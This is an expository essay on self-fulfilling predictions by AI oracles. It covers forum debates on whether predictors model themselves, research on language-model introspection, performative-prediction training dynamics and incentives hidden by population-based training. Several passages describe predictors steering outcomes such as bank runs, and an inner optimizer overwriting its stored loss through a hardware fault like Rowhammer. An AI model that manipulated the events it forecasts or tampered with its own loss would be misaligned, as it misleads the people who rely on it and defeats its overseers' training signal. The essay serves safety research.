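Demski replied that a predictor doesn't need time travel to have a good deal of information about its next answer, since its past answers may make the next one fairly predictable. He also warned against assuming that a system without an explicit search will avoid self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose someone often asks Predict-O-Matic what they will do next and tends to do whatever it answers. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its answers make the behaviour more regular still. The process approaches a fixed point even though neither the person nor the machine is searching for one. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it can predict the end state immediately.

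That reply seems right, and it narrows Maxwell's claim. His argument gives a reason to expect that a dualist won't deliberately steer events, but it doesn't rule out predictions that change what they predict by accident or through repeated honest revision.

### One mechanism for predicting and for self-modelling

Hubinger disputed the premise that dualism is the default. He argued that machine learning tends to find simple functions, meaning functions with short descriptions. Suppose the training data contain so much about the predictor that the network has to model it. The network then holds the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its model of that machinery. A network that used the same machinery for both jobs would have a shorter description. Hubinger concluded that training would favour this sharing, which he identified with the ego that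 Maxwell thought would need special code.

Maxwell objected that a predictor's machinery isn't part of the data it learns to compress. By Hubinger's logic, he said, the zip program should be able to compress its own source code into very few bytes because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger answered that the relevant description is of the model, not of the data. GPT-2's programmers specified only its general architecture, and training determined everything else about how it makes predictions.

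Maxwell granted that a predictor might be able to model itself unusually easily, but denied that this amounts to self-awareness. Similarly, someone who sees staplers on several desks may assume that they all work alike without concluding that they are a single stapler that keeps moving. The exchange ended with Hubinger still disagreeing.

Hubinger has the stronger argument about duplication, provided the data force the network to model itself. But sharing machinery is a smaller step than he suggested. A network could use its own machinery to predict a second copy of the same model on another computer without ever representing which of the two answers people are about to read. To steer, it would also have to compare the consequences of several possible answers, then use that comparison to choose one. A preference for short descriptions doesn't obviously favour either of those steps, and nobody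 in the exchange measured how strongly real training favours the first.

### A crude self-model can be enough

Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, whose example doesn't require Predict-O-Matic to simulate itself exactly. In the example, Predict-O-Matic has a simple model of a metal box on a desk, in which the box makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The box is Predict-O-Matic itself, but its model of the box doesn't have to include that fact.

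The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a hundred years. The answer depends on how much effort the owner puts into protecting the records, which depends on what the box says. So the machine works out what the box will say by finding which survival probabilities would prove accurate if announced, and which of those would produce the most paperclips. The less secure the digital records are, the more the owner will rely on paper, so the box will announce the lowest of these probabilities. Since this number would prove accurate, the machine gives it as a correct answer.

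Its belief about the box has now come true. This avoids the endless regress because the crude model doesn't need to capture a complicated machine. As Bunthut put it, "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple". The machine answers as if it wanted paperclips, although no part of it does.

The example shows that such a predictor is logically possible, but something has to cause the belief about paperclips. Steven Byrnes, who also writes on AI safety, had considered a similar case three months earlier and judged it extremely unlikely, because a false belief that one particular machine is manipulative would be a very specific error with no apparent cause. His argument is reasonable for a machine that learns about itself only from its own record, but it is less reassuring for a text predictor, whose training corpus may well include stories about manipulative oracles.

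### Belief in accurate predictors

In his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell conceded that a dualist could reach fixed points by several routes. One starts from the assumption that some machine's predictions always come true, however it works. Suppose the predictor builds its forecast like a story and revises parts that don't fit together. In its first draft the machine announces X, but that announcement would lead to X′. This contradicts the assumption, so the predictor changes the announcement to X′, which would lead to X″, and continues until announcement and outcome agree. The machine could be the predictor itself, a rival or one that nobody has built yet.

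A flawed self-simulation could also lead a predictor towards a fixed point. A predictor that underestimates its computing power might simulate a weaker version of itself, which simulates a still weaker one, until the weakest one crashes. The version just above the crash forecasts a world without a usable prediction, the next one up forecasts how people react to that forecast, and so on back to the top, with each level taking another step towards the fixed point.

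Operators could produce the same sequence by asking one question repeatedly while the machine keeps track of its previous answers. Two predictors that receive each other's forecasts could also produce it, even if neither contains any information about itself. In the comments on Maxwell's first post, Vanessa Kosoy described an even simpler learner that drifts towards a self-fulfilling prediction even though it has no information that its predictions have any effect.

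In these cases the predictor revises its forecast as the honest forecaster did, and the starting point determines where it ends up. Maxwell later discussed a method with a more worrying bias, beam search, with a commenter. Beam search generates text by keeping a fixed number of candidate continuations and discarding the least probable ones. Maxwell imagined a million candidate stories in which an important person consults a trusted predictor, each with a different answer. The search would discard the stories in which the answer turned out false and keep those in which it came true.

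But a search for probable stories also favours predictable ones. Suppose the trusted predictor is equally likely to announce a 10% or a 98% chance of bank failure, and either forecast would be accurate if announced. A story in which it announces 98% and the bank fails is then slightly more probable than one in which it announces 10% and the bank survives, by a ratio of 0.98 to 0.90. A predictor that reported the most probable story would therefore favour the bank run, even if nobody had scored its forecasts on live outcomes and it had no concept of itself. Maxwell doubted that his story-revising process would always reach a fixed point, since fixing one part of a story can spoil another. A language model that samples one token at a time doesn't search in this way unless its developers add a search or it drafts and revises before answering.

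### Making a predictor unaware of itself

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (July 2019), Byrnes had proposed making the dualist's ignorance a design goal. His system would learn to predict masked parts of a large body of data, as a descendant of GPT-2 might, but its world model would give no special status to the system, its parts or its effects. It might learn from the news that an AI project was using a certain supercomputer in Mexico without representing that project as "me". To get a cure for cancer, people would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one, then carry out the treatment themselves. Byrnes argued that a system that didn't know it physically existed wouldn't manipulate anyone or try to preserve itself.

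He recognized that the oracle's data would soon include news of its own success. It would then model the famous oracle in Mexico from the outside, as it modelled everything else, and he saw no reason why that model should agree with the oracle's actual answers. As a precaution, users could ask about scenarios in which nobody has access to an AI oracle.

One commenter doubted that anyone could build such a system on purpose. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training for accuracy would tend to produce that knowledge, and there was no clear way to tell in advance whether a system would acquire it. Another pointed out that evolution has no self-knowledge but has still produced organisms that preserve themselves and acquire resources. Byrnes himself later told Maxwell that self-unawareness shouldn't be the default assumption, because a system good at finding deep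 patterns would detect the similarity between its own workings and human thinking unless its designers had withheld information about those workings from the start.

By August 2019 he had dropped the requirement. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* he called it entirely unnecessary and suggested that it might make a predictor worse, because knowing how it came to believe something helps a predictor. He relied instead on other restrictions, including fixing the training data in advance and asking only questions that don't refer to the system. Two weeks later, in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he described how a predictor could start giving manipulative answers if it worked in an interactive setting and built those interactions into its world model. He has since added a note to the August proposal saying he is no longer excited about that direction.

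### Whether language models can predict themselves

In 2019 nobody had good evidence on how much a language model could know about its own behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this with hypothetical questions in *Looking Inward* (2025). They gave a model a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked what the second character of its response would be. They then compared its answer with what it wrote when given the prompt alone in a separate conversation. Other questions asked whether it would produce an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

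Before special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task it hadn't trained on. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To check whether this was more than pattern-matching, they trained other models on the same examples. Meta's Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

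The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from another company's model, without telling it how its answers to the hypothetical questions should change. On prompts where its behaviour changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues speculate that the model first works out internally what it would write, then reads off the relevant property. This looks much like Hubinger's shared mechanism, in which the same machinery produces an answer and predicts it. But the ability hardly appeared until the researchers trained for it, which supports Maxwell's view of the default. The models still did badly at predicting features of longer outputs, such as the name of a story's main character, and the training brought no consistent improvement on tests of coordination between copies of the same model. A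 GPT-style network has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, so it can't run a full copy of itself within one step and then use the result. This is a practical form of Maxwell's regress, and it limits the network to predictions that it can finish before its last layers.

Other researchers dispute whether results like these involve any inside knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Song and colleagues, who compared models' stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler explanation of apparent self-knowledge, which is that models predict similar models best and every model is most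 similar to itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that Binder's results are consistent with a model simulating its own computation, but argue that this doesn't show that the model represents its internal states as its own. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their internal activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well.

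*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites another experiment, in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. A different model could infer the temperature equally well from the same prompt and sentence, so the result can be explained without self-knowledge. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) also lists findings on both sides of the dispute, including evidence that models can recognize their own writing.

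For forecasting, it matters little whether this self-knowledge comes from introspection. A predictor that anticipates its own bulletin because it has studied a thousand earlier ones can account for depositors' reactions just as well as one that introspects. Accuracy matters more, and newer evidence suggests that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour when it is more complicated than a single character or word. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models from six laboratories on nine sets of behaviour, including giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and misusing tools. It measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, asked the model to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is none.

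| What the researchers asked | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact test questions | +0.35 |

Recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were no better at describing themselves than smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of which tendencies are their own. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved its descriptions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the model partly described how it had acted before the training. Demski had anticipated this difficulty in his reply to Maxwell, noting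 that a predictor can't learn its own answers in detail if they shift too quickly.

These weak scores don't rule out self-fulfilling predictions. Bunthut's machine needs only a crude belief about how the box on the desk behaves, and Maxwell's story-reviser needs only to believe that some predictor is usually right. These models do seem to have a general theory of AI assistants, which could supply either belief.

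High scores wouldn't have demonstrated steering either. Nobody acted on the models' answers in Binder's experiments, so an answer couldn't improve its own score by changing what happened next. The ability to predict the second letter of its next word doesn't give a model the ability to predict how depositors react to forecasts, or an incentive to start a bank run. An experiment on steering would need a question with two possible answers, either of which would prove accurate if published. The experimenter could then change the scoring rule to favour one or the other and check whether the model's answer changed too.

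## Training on live outcomes

Whether training could produce a forecaster that changes its answers to suit the scoring rule depends on what happens between a forecast and the model's next update. Lukas Finnveden and John Maxwell argued about this in October 2019, in the comments on Maxwell's post about the dualist predictor. They had different kinds of training in mind, which they realized only after several replies.

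Finnveden saw no reason for gradient descent to favour a dualist. He argued that training keeps whatever lowers the loss, and that a model that happened to take its own influence into account could look for fixed points and make predictions that came true. Maxwell answered that gradient descent only finds parameters that fit a given collection of situations and outcomes, so later training on data not yet collected does not affect the calculation.

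Finnveden then realized that Maxwell was imagining offline training, while he was imagining online training. He agreed that a predictor trained on a predefined set of outcomes would end up fairly dualistic. Maxwell thought that releasing a predictor into the world and scoring it on what happened next sounded like reinforcement learning, which wasn't the design he had meant. Finnveden thought the distinction was less clear, because a developer might train on live outcomes believing it was ordinary supervised learning, where every question has one right answer. With live outcomes, several answers could turn out right, and each prediction would be more like an action.

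Finnveden also proposed a cruder learner, which changes itself at random after every prediction, by a larger amount the more wrong the prediction was. Maxwell thought this sounded like gradient descent. Finnveden replied that gradient descent moves in a direction calculated on the assumption that the data stay constant, while the crude learner changes at random until its predictions work. Its changes get smaller as its errors shrink, and they stop when it reaches a prediction that is never wrong, even if that is only because people act on the prediction.

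Near the end, Finnveden pointed out that gradient descent can also carry out reinforcement learning, and asked whether a predictor rewarded for being right would find fixed points. Maxwell agreed and said he had been thinking about supervised learning. Both slightly overestimated the rewarded predictor's tendency to find fixed points, since the best-scoring forecast often isn't one. For the bank whose chance of failure is 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast, the fixed point is 50% and the best-scoring forecast is about 84%. But Finnveden's crude learner shows why the distinction between online and offline training isn't enough. Live outcomes let a forecast improve its own score, but whether training rewards this depends on how each update uses the score.

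### A learner that drifts

Vanessa Kosoy's drifting learner, described in another comment on the same post, predicts a single outcome sampled from its own probabilities, much as a GPT-style model picks its next token. Kosoy thought this was the sensible design for long outputs such as a president's inauguration speech, because a list of probabilities for every possible speech would be impossibly long and the single most likely speech would be atypical.

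Her example has two outcomes, A and B. If the learner announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B the other 1%. If it announces B, B always happens. The learner assumes that outcomes are independent of its announcements and that A has a constant probability $p$, which it estimates from past outcomes.

Suppose it starts with an estimate of 90% and refits after each large batch of outcomes, using only the latest batch. It announces A in 90% of cases, and A happens in 99% of those, so A makes up 89.1% of the new data. The next estimate is therefore 89.1%, and the one after that 88.2%. In general,

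$$p_{t+1} = 0.99\,p_t.$$

The estimate falls to 45% after 69 refits and below 1% after about 450. If A means that a bank survives and B that it fails, a forecaster that at first predicts nearly every bank will survive ends up predicting that all of them will fail, and they all fail.

The learner drifts to B because some announcements of A end in B, while no announcement of B ends in A. The drift requires no preference for B. Rewards don't enter the learner's calculation, so it would drift to B even if a correct A earned ten times the reward of a correct B. Its final estimate is also accurate. Zero is the only fixed point of $0.99p$, and the learner reaches it much as the honest forecaster did, by revising its estimate to match what happened.

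Kosoy's own version keeps all its evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. She sketched a proof that it too eventually always predicts B, as long as it starts by giving some probability to every range of values for $p$. But it gets there very slowly. Each new outcome changes the estimate less than the one before, so the average estimate shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-0.01}$, where $n$ is the number of outcomes so far. Halving it takes $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as many outcomes. If announcing A brought A about only 60% of the time, it would take fewer than six times as many. So a weak asymmetry like Kosoy's matters in practice mainly to developers who retrain on recent data and discard the rest.

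### What the gradient leaves out

The forecast $p$ appears twice in the expected score $S(p, f(p))$, once as the report and once inside $f$, the function that gives the real chance after people have reacted. Ordinary gradient descent ignores the second. By the time the training program calculates an update, the bank has either failed or survived, and the program treats that outcome as a constant. In *Partial Agency*, Demski connects this with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to hold part of a formula fixed when calculating its slope.

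Under the logarithmic score, the rate at which the expected score changes as the forecast rises is

$$\frac{f(p)-p}{p(1-p)} + f'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The fraction on the left measures the mismatch between the forecast and the real chance of failure. The term on the right measures what the forecaster gains by making the bank's fate more certain. Ordinary gradient descent follows only the mismatch. For the bank with $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$, the two terms come to:

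| Forecast | Real chance | Push from the mismatch | Push from moving the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | −0.17 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| 70% | 62% | −0.38 | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| 84% | 70.4% | −1.01 | +0.99 | −0.02 |

Suppose two learners train on live outcomes from the same bank with the same scoring rule. The learner that follows only the mismatch ends up at 50%, like the mathematician's learner in the parable. The learner that follows the total starts at 60% and climbs to about 83.5%, where the two pushes cancel.

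A developer could build the second learner deliberately by giving the training program a model of how depositors react. She could also build it without knowing that depositors read the forecasts, by using reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning compares scores that already include the effects of depositors' reactions, so it credits the forecast with those effects.

The title of a 2023 forum post, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, gives the main result for the first learner. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the paper that grew out of the post, shows that repeated retraining, repeated gradient descent, prediction markets and "no-regret" methods all lead to fixed points or close to them under suitable conditions. No-regret methods are those that, in the long run, do about as well as the best single choice in hindsight.

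The formula above covers only a forecast's effect on its own outcome. A forecast could also make later questions easier, for instance if a slightly worse answer on Monday made banks more predictable on Friday. Demski argued that supervised learning does little to train a network to do this. Monday's update weakens the parts of the network responsible for the worse answer, and Friday's update strengthens whichever parts took advantage of the easier question, whether or not they helped make it easier. Manipulation might still survive if the same parts did both, but other parts could be strengthened on Friday without having been weakened on Monday. Reinforcement learning can credit Monday's answer for Friday's success because it explicitly tracks how helpful a strategy is over time.

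Wei Dai objected that this doesn't rule out a network that manipulates the present loss. Training might produce an inner optimizer whose goal is a low number in the memory location that stores the loss. Such a network would answer well until it was capable enough to overwrite the number. Another commenter thought this very unlikely, because the goal requires a complicated model of the computer and training tends to find simpler goals first. Demski was inclined to agree, but wanted a full theory to account for Wei Dai's case.

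### Where repeated retraining ends up

For the bank in the table, each full refit cuts the forecast's distance from 50% by two fifths, so retraining converges quickly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the general condition. Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss, $\beta$ a limit on how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change, and $\varepsilon$ a limit on how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model. Retraining converges to a single stable model if $\gamma$ is above zero and

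$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

With squared error, $\gamma$ equals $\beta$, so the outcome has to move by less than one point for each one-point change in the forecast. If any of these assumptions fails, there is no general guarantee of convergence.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example in which retraining can fail to reach an accurate forecast. Applied to a share price, an oracle forecasts $\theta$ dollars and the price becomes $1 + \varepsilon\theta$ dollars. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, retraining settles on a forecast of $2, which is correct. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, every forecast is a dollar too low, so each full refit raises both the forecast and the price by a dollar, without end. With $\varepsilon$ at 1.2, the only accurate forecast is minus $5, and retraining from any ordinary price moves the forecast away from it.

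Sudden reactions to forecasts cause a different failure, in which retraining cycles endlessly, as in the deposit insurance example. In a starker example from *Performative Prediction*, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining makes the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and each is as wrong as possible. A constant forecast of one half would have a quarter of the squared error. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), jumps like this are common in practice because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

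Taking smaller gradient steps hides this problem without fixing it. If insurance starts once the published chance of failure reaches 50%, a learner that takes small steps settles near 50% instead of swinging between 5% and 60%. Its prediction rises slowly to 50% and drops more sharply after crossing it, so it publishes slightly more than 50% about 18% of the time and slightly less the rest of the time. Half the banks fail overall, so its record looks perfectly calibrated, even though no individual bank had a real chance of failure near 50%.

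Even when retraining does converge, it may do so at the worst possible place by the standard of the score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the unique stable model can have the highest loss of any model, including in cases where retraining reliably finds it. The bank is such a case under the Brier score. The average penalty for announcing $p$ is

$$0.2 + 0.2p - 0.2p^2,$$

which is highest at the honest forecast of 50%. A lender who wants low losses would consider this a defect. Someone consulting an oracle should find it reassuring, since a learner that was exploiting its influence on depositors would have ended up almost anywhere else.

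These guarantees don't transfer easily to language models. They require strong convexity, which means that the loss, plotted against the model's parameters, is shaped like a single bowl, and a neural network's loss is not. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) provides what it describes as the first convergence guarantees without that requirement. It instead makes a somewhat stronger assumption about the feedback, that the data shift only mildly when the model's predictions change. This suits an oracle in one respect, because readers react to its predictions and not directly to its parameters. But the paper leaves out the case where people react through decisions based on the predictions, which is the case that involves thresholds. Its reported experiments also use hidden layers of 8, 16 and 32 units, far smaller than those in language models.

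### Keeping whichever model scores best

Developers can also improve a forecaster without gradients, by running several versions and keeping the one with the best average score. Suppose one version always announces a 50% chance of failure and another always announces 84%, each for a separate group of banks like the one above. Neither version contains any representation of depositors. The 84% version scores better on average, so developers will keep it if the trial is long enough.

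Measuring the gap reliably would take a long trial. Even after about 3,000 forecasts, the gap is only twice the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the average. When each version forecasts a single bank, the 84% version beats the honest 50% version 70% of the time. A version that announces 96% beats the honest version 78% of the time, even though its average score is worse. A developer who compares versions on a few outcomes therefore selects for even more exaggeration than the scoring rule rewards on average.

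Bayesian learning also shifts weight among whole hypotheses, and Kosoy raised the more exotic possibility that some of those hypotheses might be agents with goals. Such an agent could predict accurately to gain influence, then issue one prediction designed to change the world irreversibly. The learner would reduce the agent's weight if that prediction proved false, perhaps too late, but would increase it if the prediction fulfilled itself. This scenario requires hypotheses far more complex than a fixed forecast, whereas selection for exaggeration happens even with forecasters as simple as the two in the bank trial.

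*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the classic experiments on selection. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. The paper defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve the score, and as hidden if the learner wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience. The experiments tested whether changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive while the performance measure stayed the same.

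The main test case was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, a program replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth, including their parameters, and then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, with squared error as the loss. The best forecast for each is zero. But if the forecast for one exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes trivial to predict. Crossing that threshold adds about 0.25 to the expected error in the current round. Unlike the forecaster in the bank example, who profits immediately, the learner has to accept a worse score now for a better one later. A myopic learner should therefore pass the test by keeping its forecasts near zero. Learners trained with ordinary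 gradient descent did pass, but those trained with population-based training and a large population often failed.

A second test used reinforcement learning in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Each agent played against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point on the next round, so constant defection earned −0.5 per round and constant cooperation earned zero. The researchers set the agents to count only the current reward, so defection was the intended behaviour and cooperation was the failure. Agents trained without selection defected. Population-based training often produced cooperation, especially with larger populations and shorter intervals between selections, because a large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent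 and frequent selection gives that agent more chances to spread.

Krueger and colleagues found that cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every round, too soon for an agent to collect its reward for having cooperated. This surprised them enough that they investigated it separately. They suggested that selection favored cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so is probably already receiving the benefit.

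To test this, they ran Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no selection among agents. Because an agent usually repeats its last move, it mostly cooperates just after cooperating, when the reward is zero, and mostly defects just after defecting, when the reward is −0.5. This can make the two actions look equally good. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, with both estimated values near −0.07. This happened only when the agent started with one artificial memory of defecting and an initial state of cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. Like Kosoy's learner, the agents that failed had not learned that they could influence the future, and their value estimates treated the results of their own habits as fixed features of the environment.

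The third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender learned to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made it accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and narrowed the user base more quickly. Population-based training caused more of this drift only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, and caused less below that level. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that population-based training can speed it up but doesn't measure how much drift real recommenders cause.

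Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a learner gives up points to make the next round easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the first two tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% in populations of ten with selection after every round. With swapping, the Q-learning agents also no longer cooperated most of the time. In the recommender simulation, it had no significant effect on the drift, and Krueger and colleagues thought it unsuited to that setting because the copies diverge and good behaviour in one may be bad in another.

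Context swapping has a more basic limitation for an oracle. It removes only the rewards that arrive after the learner has moved to another environment. If a forecaster announces 84% and frightens depositors into withdrawing, the withdrawals improve its score before it moves. A public oracle may also have no other environment to move to, since developers can copy a simulated newsreader but not a national banking system.

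These experiments are six years old and used very small learners; the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable parameter. The papers on retraining from 2021 to 2026 mostly study where a given update rule settles and how quickly, so they don't test whether adding selection to a well-behaved rule would bring the incentive back. This gap matters because people can also do the selection by hand. A company that trains its forecasters by ordinary gradient descent, tries several of them on the public and keeps the one with the best record is applying the same kind of selection that population-based training automates.

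## Training on a fixed text corpus

A forecaster can benefit from triggering the bank run it predicts only if the outcome is undecided when the forecast appears. In GPT-style pretraining, the outcomes are already fixed, because people wrote the corpus before training began and each token stays the same whatever probability the network gives it.

### The next word is already there

Suppose a corpus contains many similar descriptions of a bank in trouble, each followed by the words "In the end, the bank". The next word is "survives" in 70% of them and "fails" in the other 30%. A network that gives "survives" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.611 nats on that word (a nat is the unit of loss when the formula uses natural logarithms). If it gives "survives" 90% instead, its average loss is 0.765 nats. The forecaster faced the same average penalties when her forecast could not affect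 the bank's chances.

How readers would have reacted to a prediction makes no difference, because the text is already written. Even if a published 30% chance of failure would have started a bank run and a published 10% would have calmed depositors, the passages end the same way. In the notation used for live training, the response function is flat, so its slope $f'(p)$ is zero. The term that rewarded moving the outcome disappears, and the remaining mismatch term pushes the network's prediction towards 70% from either side.

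With the same score and enough text, reinforcement learning and population-based selection would settle on 70% just as gradient descent does, because a fixed corpus offers no reward for steering. If trained on live outcomes, these methods could reinforce steering that ordinary gradient descent would not.

During pretraining, the network also can't use one prediction to make the next one easier. A passage of 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 separate predictions, and each is based on the real text so far, never on the network's earlier predictions. If the network predicted "fails" and the author wrote "survives", the next prediction is based on text that includes "survives". This differs from the supervised test that Krueger and colleagues ran, where a learner could make predictions that scored worse in one round but made the next round trivial.

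In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Steven Byrnes calls this kind of learning "postdiction", which means guessing something that has already happened, like the answer printed at the back of a book. GPT-3 is his main example, since somebody probably wrote the hidden word years before the training. He contrasts it with a passenger who predicts at 8:00 that her train will arrive early. When it arrives late, at 9:15, she asks what she should have concluded from what she knew at 8:00. Byrnes thinks people rarely learn this way. A system that trains only on postdiction can still become good at forecasting, because surprises become rarer as it learns and it anticipates them further in advance, but it never learns from forecasts it has given anyone.

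A commenter on the post agreed and said this was part of why GPT-3, and maybe its successors, had no incentive to behave like Predict-O-Matic.

### Dai's claim and his second thoughts

Wei Dai had made the argument in general form two years earlier, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). He claimed that supervised training eliminates self-confirming predictions if two conditions hold. First, during training, only an automated program may see the system's output, and that program may only measure how far the output is from the correct answer, called the label. Second, the output must not influence the label, so the people who prepare the label may see the question but not the system's answer. A text corpus meets the second condition without special effort, at least until it includes text written by earlier models.

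Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that a physical computer calculates the loss, and a capable system might find a way to interfere with that computer. Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, answered that gradient descent wouldn't optimize for such interference. He thought the worry belonged to inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained network pursues the goal it was trained on rather than another goal that happens to fit the training data.

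Dai compared two networks that training might produce. One might minimize the distance between its answer and the label. The other might minimize only a number in memory, like the inner optimizer Dai described in reply to Demski. The two behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so the loss can't distinguish them. He then realized that even the first network could reduce the distance by changing the label instead of its answer. Developers want a network that minimizes the distance while treating the label as something it can't influence, even when it can. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

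Dai originally claimed that self-confirming predictions couldn't happen, but he later added a note saying that he had changed his mind. He now makes the weaker claim that the training procedure doesn't search for them. He says supervised learning still has two advantages over reinforcement learning. Its loss is usually simpler to calculate, which makes the calculation harder to corrupt. It also doesn't explore, so it can't find a way to corrupt the calculation by chance and then repeat it. If tampering occurs anyway, an inner optimizer must have searched for it.

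Byrnes's 2021 post explains the second advantage using Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. Suppose that for certain parameter settings $\theta$, running the network triggers this fault and corrupts the stored loss. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the loss the program is supposed to calculate and $\tilde{\ell}(\theta)$ the value actually stored. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients, derives $\nabla\ell$ from the formulas of the intended calculation and never calculates $\nabla\tilde{\ell}$. If a network triggered the fault by chance, training would therefore be about as likely to remove this behaviour as to strengthen it.

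Trial and error, by contrast, makes a change, reads the number in memory and keeps the change if the number is lower, so it follows $\tilde{\ell}$ and would keep improving the attack. Numerical differentiation would too. It nudges each parameter in turn and runs the network again, which takes a million and one runs for a network with a million parameters. Byrnes concedes that a memory fault could also scramble the gradient, but generally not in a way that locks the fault in and refines it. Ordinary gradient descent ignores corrupted memory, as it ignored depositors, because neither appears in the formula it differentiates.

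He also shows how a label can come to depend on the learner's predictions without anyone noticing. Suppose people secretly watch a learner's predictions of share prices. If it keeps predicting that a price will rise, they decide the share is undervalued and buy it, which raises the price. If it keeps predicting a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against shares. Its predictions of falls then often turn out wrong and its predictions of rises seldom do, so it gradually stops predicting falls. Kosoy's learner drifts in the same way, but here the developers believed the system was only watching. Byrnes suggests not looking at the learner's predictions until its training is over, keeping any action based on them out of its data, or telling it that people acted on them. A fixed archive avoids the problem because people's actions now can't change the prices it records.

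### Preparing for later words

A network trained on fixed labels can still learn to do calculations at one token that help it predict later ones. In a transformer, the type of network behind GPT models, the calculations at each token can use intermediate results from earlier tokens. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over the passage, so it takes later tokens into account as well. Suppose that working out early in a passage that a bank is insolvent uses some capacity and raises the loss on the current token by 0.01 nats, but lowers it by 0.02 nats on each of the next ten. The total loss falls by 0.19 nats, so training favours working this out early.

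Pretraining doesn't produce a fully myopic system, because it can favour a worse score on one token to improve the scores on others. But the network passes forward only computation that helps it predict later words. It can't change those words, because the training text is fixed.

Looking ahead can also help a model predict the current word. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Byrnes gives the example of "I bought", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word after it. If 20% of the things a person might plausibly have bought begin with a vowel sound, a good predictor gives "an" about 20% of the combined probability of "a" and "an". A commenter later built an experiment on this example and concluded that GPT-3 probably does look ahead. We would expect any good predictor of English to do this, and it doesn't influence what the person bought.

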